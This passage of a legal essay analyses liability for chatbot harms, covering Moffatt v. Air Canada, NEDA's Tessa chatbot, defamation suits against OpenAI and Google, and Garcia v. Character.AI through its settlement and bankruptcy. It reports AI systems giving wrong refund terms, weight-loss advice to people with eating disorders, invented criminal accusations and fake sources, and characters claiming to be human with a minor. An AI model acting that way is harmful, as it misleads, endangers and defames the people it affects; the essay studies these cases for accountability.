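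Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned the bar on late claims. Moffatt bought both tickets at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November. Months of emails followed, and in February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still would not pay the difference, but it offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they never accepted. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, then took the dispute to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

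The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, found that Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. He thought it reasonable to rely on the chatbot, because a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. He also accepted that Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full fare.

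Air Canada's best-known defence was that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". That description is his reading of the airline's argument, though people often repeat it as the airline's own claim.

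The argument was weak even without that reading, because employers are generally liable for what their employees say on the job. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website and held the airline responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or an interactive one. He did not need vicarious liability or a theory of what software can intend. California has since barred defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but Rivers rejected that excuse under ordinary negligence law.

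The chatbot may not have used a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have typed in the wrong rule. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described the ruling as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools.

The ruling also contains little analysis of carelessness. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he had no evidence about how the airline had built or tested it. He relied mainly on the airline's failure to explain why customers should trust the web page over the chatbot, or check one against the other. The law academic Steve Hedley, in an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), cautioned that the ruling was "a low-level decision" that analysed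 the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but did not give the tribunal the relevant pages, so a company that submitted a clear term might do better.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages should probably have been $670.88, because two calculations in the decision are each off by $10, both in Air Canada's favor. The decision doesn't mention an outside supplier of the chatbot. If there was one, pursuing it would have cost Air Canada more in legal fees than it could have recovered.

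### How Tessa came to give diet tips

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) and its vendor disagreed publicly about what their contract allowed. NEDA had funded researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, to build Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders who never receive treatment. Fitzsimmons-Craft told KFF Health News that only 20% of people with eating disorders get formal help.

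The researchers gave Tessa a limited set of prewritten replies because they did not think AI was ready for these users. "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails," Fitzsimmons-Craft said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Futurism reported that they tested this version in a six-month clinical trial and that NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Cass, a mental health chatbot company, ran it for NEDA for free.

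Later that year Cass added generative AI to all its products, including Tessa. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, described the change as a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature", which allowed the chatbot to compose new replies. The version tested in the trial could not do this. Tessa kept its name and its place on NEDA's website, so visitors had no obvious sign that the software had changed.

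On 31 March 2023, NEDA told volunteers that it would close its helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, and expand its use of "AI-assisted technology", naming Tessa. Helpline workers had voted to unionise, and former workers called the closure anti-union, which NEDA denied. Its vice president, Lauren Smolar, said that rising call numbers and a largely volunteer staff were creating more legal liability and longer waits, according to Fortune (2023). One volunteer tried Tessa after hearing the news and got links unrelated to her questions.

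In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It mentioned "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, it gave her weight-loss advice, including a weekly target and a daily calorie limit. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA at first dismissed her account in a statement it later deleted, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). On 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

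NEDA blamed Cass. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said Cass had never told the organisation about the changes, which it "did not and would not have approved". In a statement to Cheddar's *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line*, NEDA said its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". But Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. Neither side published the contract. Both organisations apologised.

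The upgrade may not explain everything that went wrong. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity, complained that Tessa was telling users to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the wording was soon gone. Rauws told Michigan Public that this text was scripted, not produced by generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If both are right, somebody else had added lines to a script that the researchers believed they controlled. Ostroff thought the distinction did not matter to the people reading the advice.

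Rauws also described an incident from early 2023, in which NEDA told Cass that a generated answer fell outside its guidelines. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. This factual dispute matters most for NEDA's responsibility to users. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen a reply that a purely scripted Tessa could not have produced, and had good reason to find out what had changed before NEDA promoted the chatbot to callers who were losing their helpline.

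Press coverage of the affair does not mention a lawsuit. If a user had relapsed and sued, NEDA would have been the obvious first defendant, since it had chosen the audience and called Tessa "a meaningful prevention resource". Not knowing about the upgrade would have helped NEDA less if it could have found the problem with a few simple test questions. A claim against Cass would also have been plausible, because Cass made the upgrade and knew what Tessa was for.

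### Walters v. OpenAI

Moffatt and Maxwell had both used the chatbots they complained about. Someone defamed by a chatbot may never have used it, so the parties in a defamation case argue about different issues.

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a publisher, but Judge Tracie Cason refused in a one-page order, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*. She granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025 for three independent reasons.

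Cason's first reason concerned the warnings and depended on who the reader was. A statement can count as published if only one person reads it, but to be defamatory it must also be one that a reasonable person in that reader's position would take as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things. It had warned him that it could not open the link he supplied and had no information from the period when the lawsuit was filed. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.

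Walters's lawyers had objected that relying on warnings lets OpenAI behave like a "neighborhood gossip" who admits that a rumour may be untrue and then repeats it (Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025). The objection has some force, since a newspaper could not escape libel law by printing "this may be wrong" above every article. Cason's finding also depended heavily on one well-informed reader, so a small warning under the text box might not protect OpenAI if a less careful reader believed the accusation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, adds that disclaimers may count for less as people come to trust AI at work.

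The second reason was fault. A model has no state of mind that a court can examine, so the court looks at the conduct of the people who built and ran it. Under the negligence standard, it compares that conduct with what a reasonable publisher would have done. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make false statements. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however much care it took, which is strict liability. Walters had offered no evidence of the precautions a reasonable company would have taken.

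The tribunal in Moffatt's case ruled against Air Canada, accepting the chatbot's wrong answer and the company's failure to explain it in place of proof of carelessness. Cason would not do the same for Walters, who lost his case against OpenAI for lack of evidence. Part of the difference is that a small-claims tribunal is less demanding. A better reason is that Air Canada only had to state its own refund policy correctly, and it had the right answer on another page, while OpenAI would have to prevent false statements about anyone a user might ask about.

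In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman called the lawsuit terrible but saw a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice. OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets that standard itself, and smaller developers may struggle to meet it.

Walters was also a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), this required clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that it was probably circulating false information. OpenAI could know that ChatGPT makes mistakes without knowing that a particular sentence about Walters was false, and nobody at the company had seen that sentence. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce errors as "industry-leading", and Walters called no witness to dispute this.

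The third reason concerned damages. Walters admitted in his deposition that the statement had caused him no loss, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Tedone explains that an English claimant with the same facts would face a similar obstacle, because the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation and the only reader did not believe the accusation.

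### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, filed a suit with fewer of these weaknesses. He says he complained to Google repeatedly before the statements he is suing over appeared, and that people who were not AI experts read some of those statements. The facts below are his allegations, as the Delaware Superior Court set them out in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) before ruling on Google's motion to dismiss.

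Starbuck found in December 2023 that Bard, Google's first language-model chatbot, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. He complained on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee corresponded with him, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into Gemini. Starbuck sent further complaints on 31 July and 12 August 2025, which Google's legal department received.

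The lawsuit is about 22 outputs from Google's AI tools between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Several state that women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, and others accuse him of sexual offences against minors. The rest include invented criminal convictions, a false claim of military service, a shooting, and participation in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck alleges that the tools also made up sources. Google has not argued that any of the 22 statements is true. The statements from Bard are background, and Starbuck is not seeking damages for them, although Claims Journal described the suit as one about Bard.

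Google argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, actual malice or damage. Judge Meghan Adams rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026. Under Delaware's test, Starbuck only had to show that success was possible, not probable.

On the question of publication, Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements. He alleged that his children and colleagues had, and that two unnamed people had approached him about things they had learned from Google's AI. He also relied on an answer from the AI, which said that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that he was calling its AI a habitual liar while believing this figure. Adams replied that she could not assume at this stage that the AI's answers were always false. Her reply is legally correct, but the figure is poor evidence. A chatbot can produce a precise number without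 access to usage records, and Starbuck will need Google's logs to support it.

Actual malice was harder to prove because, when the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must eventually show that the particular people responsible for the publication knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Nobody at Google read these replies before users did, whereas someone at a newspaper usually reads an article before it appears. Finding such a person would be harder still if an unsupervised agent posted the defamatory article itself. Starbuck offered two ways around the problem.

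One of Starbuck's theories was that Google had deliberately designed its AI to harm him. He cited the AI's "admission" that it was engineered to be biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced that output. Adams called the theory "sensational" but declined to rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the AI could examine its own programming and had reported it accurately. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) also singled out this theory. It seems the weakest part of the case, because language models readily produce plausible accounts of their own design, and a user who suspects political bias can easily steer one towards confirming it. At least one of the errors also has a more ordinary possible explanation. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely placed him at the Capitol attack,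 and Google's AI could have garbled news reports about that dispute.

He also relied on the warnings to prove actual malice. This argument is much more persuasive because it addresses the gap in the evidence that defeated Walters. Both letters to the legal department came before the first of the 22 outputs. If the letters identified the false claims, and the right people at Google read them and did nothing, those people knowingly let the system keep producing particular falsehoods. The later outputs are probably stronger evidence than the early ones because Google had more time to act. The first listed output came two days after the second letter, and the last came more than two months after it. The Capitol claim appeared on four separate dates in August.

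Google objected that Starbuck had not attached the letters to his complaint and that lawyers, not engineers, had received them. Adams noted that Google had not produced the letters either. She wrote that building and managing an AI tool is a team effort, and she was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for policing its output. Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. That may be important at trial, because correcting a model's errors about one person is harder than editing a web page, though a company can block certain answers without retraining the model.

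On damages, Google relied on the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives and where courts do not presume that a defamatory statement caused harm. Adams found Starbuck's account of emotional distress sufficient even under that law. Starbuck said that he feared an attack on his family, that he had received death threats, and that police had arrested someone for threatening to kill him.

Google had relied on *Walters* throughout, particularly on the effect of disclaimers. Adams distinguished the case mainly because it was decided at a later stage. The Georgia court had evidence of which warnings Riehl received and what he knew, while she had no record of which disclaimers Google had shown to whom. She also noted that Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

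Her ruling therefore doesn't conflict with *Walters*, which also survived a motion to dismiss before failing on the evidence. Google assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question, and she took no position on whether Starbuck's claim is viable under defamation law. She also did not decide whether the disclaimers protect Google or whether anyone there acted with actual malice. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the two unnamed readers would eventually have to be identified and questioned. No later ruling or award of damages appears to have followed by early December 2026.

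Google's three arguments did not include Section 230. Krista Baughman, one of Starbuck's lawyers and therefore not a neutral source, wrote in *Defamation by chatbot* (2026) that no court had explicitly extended the law's immunity to generative AI output. Her best argument is that when a chatbot invents an accusation, the victim has no human author to sue instead of the company. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026), in *Can AI Libel You?*, also think Section 230 does not cover AI-generated content.

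### Claims with measurable losses

Starbuck's fame makes his case harder to win, because a private plaintiff generally does not have to prove actual malice to recover for proven losses. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that Google's AI Overview, the summary at the top of its search results, falsely told potential customers that the state attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. According to the complaint, customers cancelled contracts. Quinn Emanuel reported that the company is seeking more than $100 million. When Wolf River served the suit in March 2025, it put its losses for the previous year at $24.7 million.

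These are also only allegations. The one notable ruling so far was procedural. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had moved it too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) identified disclaimers and unproven harm as common reasons for early AI defamation suits to fail. But a business with cancelled contracts can say who read the statement and what it cost, which Walters could not.

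The Munich Regional Court went further against Google on 28 May 2026, when it issued a preliminary injunction barring the company from repeating certain false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The summaries had wrongly linked the publishers to scams. ASIS International reported that the court treated the text as Google's own content and found that a warning to check the answer was not enough to protect the company. Google said it would appeal.

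The Munich order temporarily requires Google to stop making the statements, so it avoids much of the American argument about what somebody at the company knew. For a small business, such an order may be more useful than a claim for damages, because it stops the false statement while customers are still reading it and the business doesn't have to identify an employee who was at fault.

### When a company can pass the cost to its vendor

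Google and OpenAI built the models behind their own chatbots, so they have no outside developer to share the blame. Most companies, like NEDA, rent at least part of the system. A customer can usually ignore that arrangement. The tribunal held that Air Canada is responsible for all the information on its website, and that would be true whether its own staff or a contractor had built the chatbot. The company pays the customer and must then try to recover the money from the vendor.

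Whether a company can recover its losses from the chatbot's vendor depends mainly on the contract and on who caused the error. If Air Canada had given a vendor an out-of-date refund policy and the chatbot had repeated it, the vendor would have done its job. The airline would have a much better claim if it had supplied the correct policy and an update had caused the chatbot to generate a different one. It could base that claim on a promise that the software would meet a certain standard, or on an indemnity, a clause in which the vendor agrees to cover the company's losses from certain claims.

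Tessa's case would depend on which account of the contract is true. If Cass had agreed to run only the scripted programme, adding generative AI was a breach, and NEDA could have tried to recover anything it had to pay an injured user. If the contract allowed the upgrade, as Rauws says, NEDA had accepted a risk that it apparently did not understand. Cass provided the service for free, so a generous indemnity is unlikely. If NEDA did report a generated answer in early 2023, Cass could also argue that the charity should have switched Tessa off then, or at least stopped promoting it.

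The timing of a complaint matters in defamation too. A retailer that learns its rented chatbot is calling a local builder a fraud may be unable to correct the model, but it can take the chatbot offline that afternoon. If it leaves the chatbot running while it waits for the vendor to act, it will have difficulty making the vendor pay for what customers read in the meantime.

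## Character.AI: characters made by users, run on one company's model

Users created most of the characters on Character.AI, according to Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, and the company's model played them. A retailer that rents a chatbot, by contrast, usually writes the instructions itself. After a boy who had talked to several characters for months died by suicide, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, but not any user who had designed a character.

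### Who makes the character

The name, description and "definition" that a creator writes for a character serve the same function as the instructions behind a company's own chatbot. Users can also write a "persona" for themselves, a role that affects how characters respond to them. The creator, the company and the user can therefore all shape one conversation. Garcia alleged that the company's part mattered most. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted in its May 2025 order that it is uncertain how much a user's own persona adds.

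Characters made by different users can share habits that none of their creators chose. According to Garcia's complaint, characters stuttered to convey nervousness, used filler sounds, and displayed an ellipsis as if someone were typing, and many insisted that they were real people when users asked. The ellipsis can only have come from the company. It is harder to tell whether the company or the creator is responsible for a character's claim to be real, because a creator who writes a medieval queen wants the model to stay in character, and a queen would say that she is real.

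The company had much broader control than any creator. Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that in 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. A creator could have rewritten or withdrawn a character but could not have checked users' ages. Creators still make choices that matter, such as giving a character the risky role of licensed therapist. But the company decided whether the app would accept that label and whether children could talk to the character.

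### The death of Sewell Setzer

Garcia alleges the following. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded the app on 14 April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mainly to characters that imitated figures from the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic and sexual. Within a couple of months he was dependent on the app. He withdrew from his family, left his school's junior basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version.

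His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged messages with one of the characters, and died by suicide that day.

Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human and to keep children engaged by replacing their real relationships. The defendants would probably have disputed at trial how much the app contributed to her son's illness, but no jury heard evidence on that question.

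### A product with words inside it

Judge Anne Conway's order let nearly all of Garcia's claims continue. Character.AI did not invoke Section 230. It argued that it provided a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims because Florida imposes strict liability only for products. The legal restatement that Florida's courts follow gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products.

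Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products, and that they had rejected product claims over a violent video game and *Dungeons & Dragons* books for that reason. But she found a useful comparison in a suit against Lyft, in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial court treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned its design, not any idea it expressed.

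Garcia had objected both to what the characters said about sex and suicide and to the app's design. She complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that these alleged defects had made the harmful conversations possible. She held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

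That distinction works well for an age check, which operates the same way whatever the characters say, but less well for mannerisms, since a stutter in a chat window is text. Goldman called the distinction nonsensical. He argued that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are a developer's expression. He also argued that a missing age check could never be a defect, because the First Amendment prevented the government from requiring one. That last argument became much weaker a month later, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites.

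For negligence, Garcia had to show that the defendants owed her son a duty of care. A hospital that confines a patient can owe a duty to prevent suicide, but she conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of Sewell, and Conway found no authority for treating control of an app as equivalent to custody. Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk. Conway held that Garcia had adequately alleged such a duty, which arose when the defendants released the app to the public. That reasoning applies far better to the company than to a hobbyist who wrote one character's definition.

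The claim that the company failed to warn parents also survived, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. The deceptive practices claim survived on the basis that he believed the characters were real. Garcia had not specifically alleged that he thought the therapist characters held licences, so an adult who knew the characters were artificial might have a weaker claim on the same facts.

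Conway permanently dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. She wrote that the necessary "outrageous" conduct typically requires offensive physical contact, and that everything here had happened through electronic devices. The conduct was also directed at Sewell rather than his mother, who had not been present. Goldman asked why the judge separated mother from son when Garcia was also suing on behalf of his estate. The emphasis on physical contact is a poor fit for chatbots, because the conduct of a company whose product works only through conversation could almost never meet that requirement, however bad it was.

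### Whether a model's output is speech

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. They relied on the right of Character.AI's users to receive speech. Conway allowed this because the Supreme Court has let sellers defend their customers' rights, including a beer seller who challenged a law that stopped young men, but not young women, from buying weak beer.

The defendants still had to show that the characters' replies were speech. They compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway replied that they had not explained how the two were alike. She wrote that speech expresses something, and she looked for a person who was expressing it. She drew on an opinion about social media moderation in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to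 remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts qualify. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked similar "at this stage" and declined to hold that it was speech.

FIRE called the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory. In a brief supporting the company's request for an immediate appeal, it argued that the law must protect AI output as it does expression created with any other tool, and that higher courts should not have to wait years to rule. Goldman wrote that words strung together are speech by definition and that the only sensible question for the judge was who was speaking.

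He thought the defendants had helped to cause the confusion. By relying on the listeners' rights, they avoided saying who published the replies. If someone later sued for defamation, they could still argue that they were not the publishers. A company that claims a chatbot's words as its own speech gets a stronger constitutional defence but also becomes easier to blame for them.

Garcia replied that a chatbot's output lacks the intent to express anything. Her side also blamed the design for the harm. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* identifies human-like design as the feature that misleads users into attributing human qualities to AI. The centre advises Garcia's lawyers, so its account is partisan.

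FIRE is probably right that readers keep a First Amendment interest in text that a model composed. A law forbidding chatbots to criticise the president would obviously threaten free speech, whoever the speaker is. But accepting this would not have ended Garcia's case, because American courts award damages for fraud and defamation, which consist of speech, and her complaint about age checks did not depend on anything a character had written. The case settled before an appeal court could decide either question.

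### Google as the maker of a part

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, an early conversational model. Garcia alleged that they wanted to release LaMDA in 2021 and that Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to start their company. In May 2023 Google agreed to supply it with cloud computing and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, just over five months after Sewell's death, Google licensed the company's model in a deal worth $2.7 billion and rehired the founders. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) described this as an unusual way of "acquiring" a company without buying it.

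Google denied liability, saying it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI and had been only an investor and service provider. It also said Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google component in the app or shown that Google had helped integrate one.

Florida law makes the supplier of a part liable if the part was defective and caused the harm. The supplier of a sound part can also be liable if the plaintiff shows that the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the finished product, that the integration made the product defective, and that this defect caused the harm.

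Google had made the technology behind LaMDA public. Conway wrote that if Garcia meant only that Character.AI had built something similar, Google had not supplied a part. She compared this to an earlier case in which a court refused to treat brand-name drug companies as suppliers to generic manufacturers that had copied their labels.

But Garcia also alleged that the model behind Character.AI was invented and first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. Conway found that this involvement supported the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Garcia alleged that the model was defective because its human-like manner led Sewell to read too much into its replies.

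The chips are the weakest part of this reasoning. Running a model is different from building it into an app, and most AI companies rent chips. Conway herself cited a case in which a manufacturer had designed car seats with Saturn, and the court found that this collaboration alone was not substantial participation in integrating the seats into the car. By that standard, a tailored cloud contract is weak evidence of substantial participation. The claim that the model began at Google is much stronger, but Garcia made it "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they believe without first-hand proof. Comparing the two companies' code and training records might have shown whether it was true.

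### Helping with knowledge of the harm

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character.AI. This claim requires that Character.AI committed a wrong, that Google actually knew of it, and that Google gave substantial help. Carelessness or ignoring warning signs is not enough, but Google need not have supplied any part of the product.

Conway inferred from Google's internal research into the dangers of its models that Google may have known about a defect. She compared this to a fraud case in which a Wells Fargo investigator examined a swindler's accounts and quickly noticed unusual activity. Google objected that strict product liability does not depend on what anyone knew, so nobody could knowingly assist the wrong. Conway answered that a helper can know about a defect even where the law does not require the manufacturer to know.

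In deciding whether Google had helped Character.AI, she had to address *Twitter v. Taamneh*. The Supreme Court held in that 2023 case that Twitter had not aided the terrorist group ISIS by letting it use a service open to everyone. Google's cloud services, by contrast, were allegedly available only to sophisticated customers and adapted to Character.AI's needs.

The inference about knowledge seems too generous to Garcia. Google's researchers had worried that people would treat fluent text as if someone accountable had written it. That concern applies to every chatbot, and a company can hold it without knowing that a particular app is harming children. If such research proved knowledge, a developer that studied its models' risks would be in a worse legal position than one that didn't. Complaints about Character.AI itself, sent to Google while Google was supplying the chips, would have been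 far better evidence.

### Selling access, or publishing the weights

Goldman read the component ruling as a threat to every company that lets others build on its models. He warned that strict liability for their customers' apps would push developers to offer only their own finished products. The order is somewhat narrower than that, because it allows liability only if the component is defective or its maker substantially participated in integrating it. It also came from one trial judge at an early stage of the case.

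A company that sells access to its model over the internet clearly supplies a part, because the customer's app cannot reply to anyone without the model. The plaintiff would have to show that the model itself was defective or that the developer had helped to integrate it. A defect would be difficult to show if the complaint is about the model's human-like manner, which many customers want in a general-purpose model. Ordinary technical support would probably carry no more weight as evidence of integration than the seat manufacturer's work with Saturn. A developer would be at greater risk if its engineers tuned the model for a companion app or helped to write the characters.

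Aiding and abetting would be hard to prove against a developer that sells to anyone on standard terms, since that resembles what Twitter did. The case against the developer would be stronger if it received detailed reports about one app and kept adapting its service for that app.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Conway's treatment of public technology may not protect these developers, because the public material in her example was know-how, and Character.AI would still have had to build its own model from it. Weights are a finished, working model, so a plaintiff could argue that whoever published them had supplied a part to everyone for free.

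The publisher would have good defenses. It usually plays no role in the finished app and may not know that the app exists. Conway quoted a definition of "product" as property "distributed commercially", which may not cover a free download. If an operator retrained the model, the operator could have introduced the defect.

Character.AI eventually became an operator of this kind. It moved from developing its own models to retraining open-weight ones to save money, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). That article drew on a report by the news site 404 Media about a court declaration by Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams. Someone harmed after that change would find it much harder than Garcia did to blame the company that first trained the model.

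### The founders

Shazeer and De Freitas argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them personally. Garcia conceded that it had none under the ordinary rules, but she relied on an exception for shareholders who dominate a company so completely that it has no real independent existence, and who use it for an improper purpose that injures the plaintiff.

This test is demanding because people are allowed to form companies to limit their personal liability. Garcia alleged that the founders had personally coded much of the model, that they had set up the company to avoid Google's safety procedures, and that their return to Google had left behind "a shell of a company". Conway thought these allegations could conceivably be enough. The founders had not filed evidence to rebut them, explaining that they had not realised Garcia was relying on this exception. Conway denied their motions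 for the time being, giving Garcia 90 days to gather evidence before they could try again. She did not decide whether the founders were liable or whether the court could try the claims against them.

The shell-company allegation matters more now that the company is bankrupt, but it is still unproven. Character.AI ran its app for more than two years after the founders left.

### The settlement

On 7 January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others. Fortune (2026) reported a "settlement in principle" with undisclosed terms and no admission of liability in the filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*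 shows that the settlement was still pending in late February, while an Orlando law firm claimed a share of the fees.

The settlement left the component theory untested. Google may have settled because it had lost its motion and might have had to hand over internal research on chatbot safety. How the two companies divided the cost is unknown.

A settlement with families does not bind state governments, and Kentucky brought its own case against Character.AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), other states later showed the scale of the business by citing company records, described in Kentucky's complaint, of more than 21.6 million American accounts. Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) reported that about 2.1 million of the accounts belong to registered minors. The true number of children may be higher, since some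 will have given a false age.

### What bankruptcy does to a claim

Character Technologies, the company that makes Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

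The company listed possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators among the causes of its failure, but it had been in financial difficulty from the start. Its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, while it was spending $10 million a month on computing alone in 2025. Bot Mutiny reported that the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026. The lawsuits therefore probably hastened the failure of a business that already cost too much to run.

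A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company, so injured people file claims with the bankruptcy court and wait. States can usually continue to enforce their consumer laws, though they cannot simply collect a money judgment. Secured lenders are paid first from the assets that secure their loans, and the costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers' fees, also come before ordinary debts. People with injury claims usually rank alongside unpaid suppliers and share whatever remains in proportion to what the company owes them. Insurance may help if the policy covers the harm and earlier claims have not used it up.

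Selling the business normally makes things harder for people with claims against the company. Character Technologies asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, a buyer can take over the app and its characters without taking on most of the old lawsuits. Those claims stay with the former owner, which keeps the sale proceeds but no longer has a business.

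This makes a solvent model developer matter much more to a claimant. The pause on lawsuits generally protects only the bankrupt company, so a plaintiff who had not settled could continue against Google. How much Google would owe depends partly on the state. Suppose a jury awards a family $10 million and puts 80% of the fault on Character.AI and 20% on Google. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Google would owe $2 million. If the bankruptcy paid ordinary creditors ten cents on the dollar, the family would collect another $800,000 and lose the remaining $7.2 million. Some other states can require any one liable defendant to pay the full award, so Google could owe all $10 million there.

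A family harmed by a character that ran on free, downloaded weights might have no such company to sue. Its lawyers would have to show that the publisher of the weights was liable, on a theory that no court accepted in *Garcia*.

### The sale and the states

Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general, from 39 states and the District of Columbia, told the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to deal with outstanding safety and privacy problems. *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists characters that the states allege posed as licensed professionals, encouraged children to use illegal drugs or encouraged them to hide things from their parents. In their notice, the attorneys general asked for protections covering child safety, age checks and users' data, and reserved their right to object later. The company's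 draft sale contract included none of the nine conditions the states had set, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

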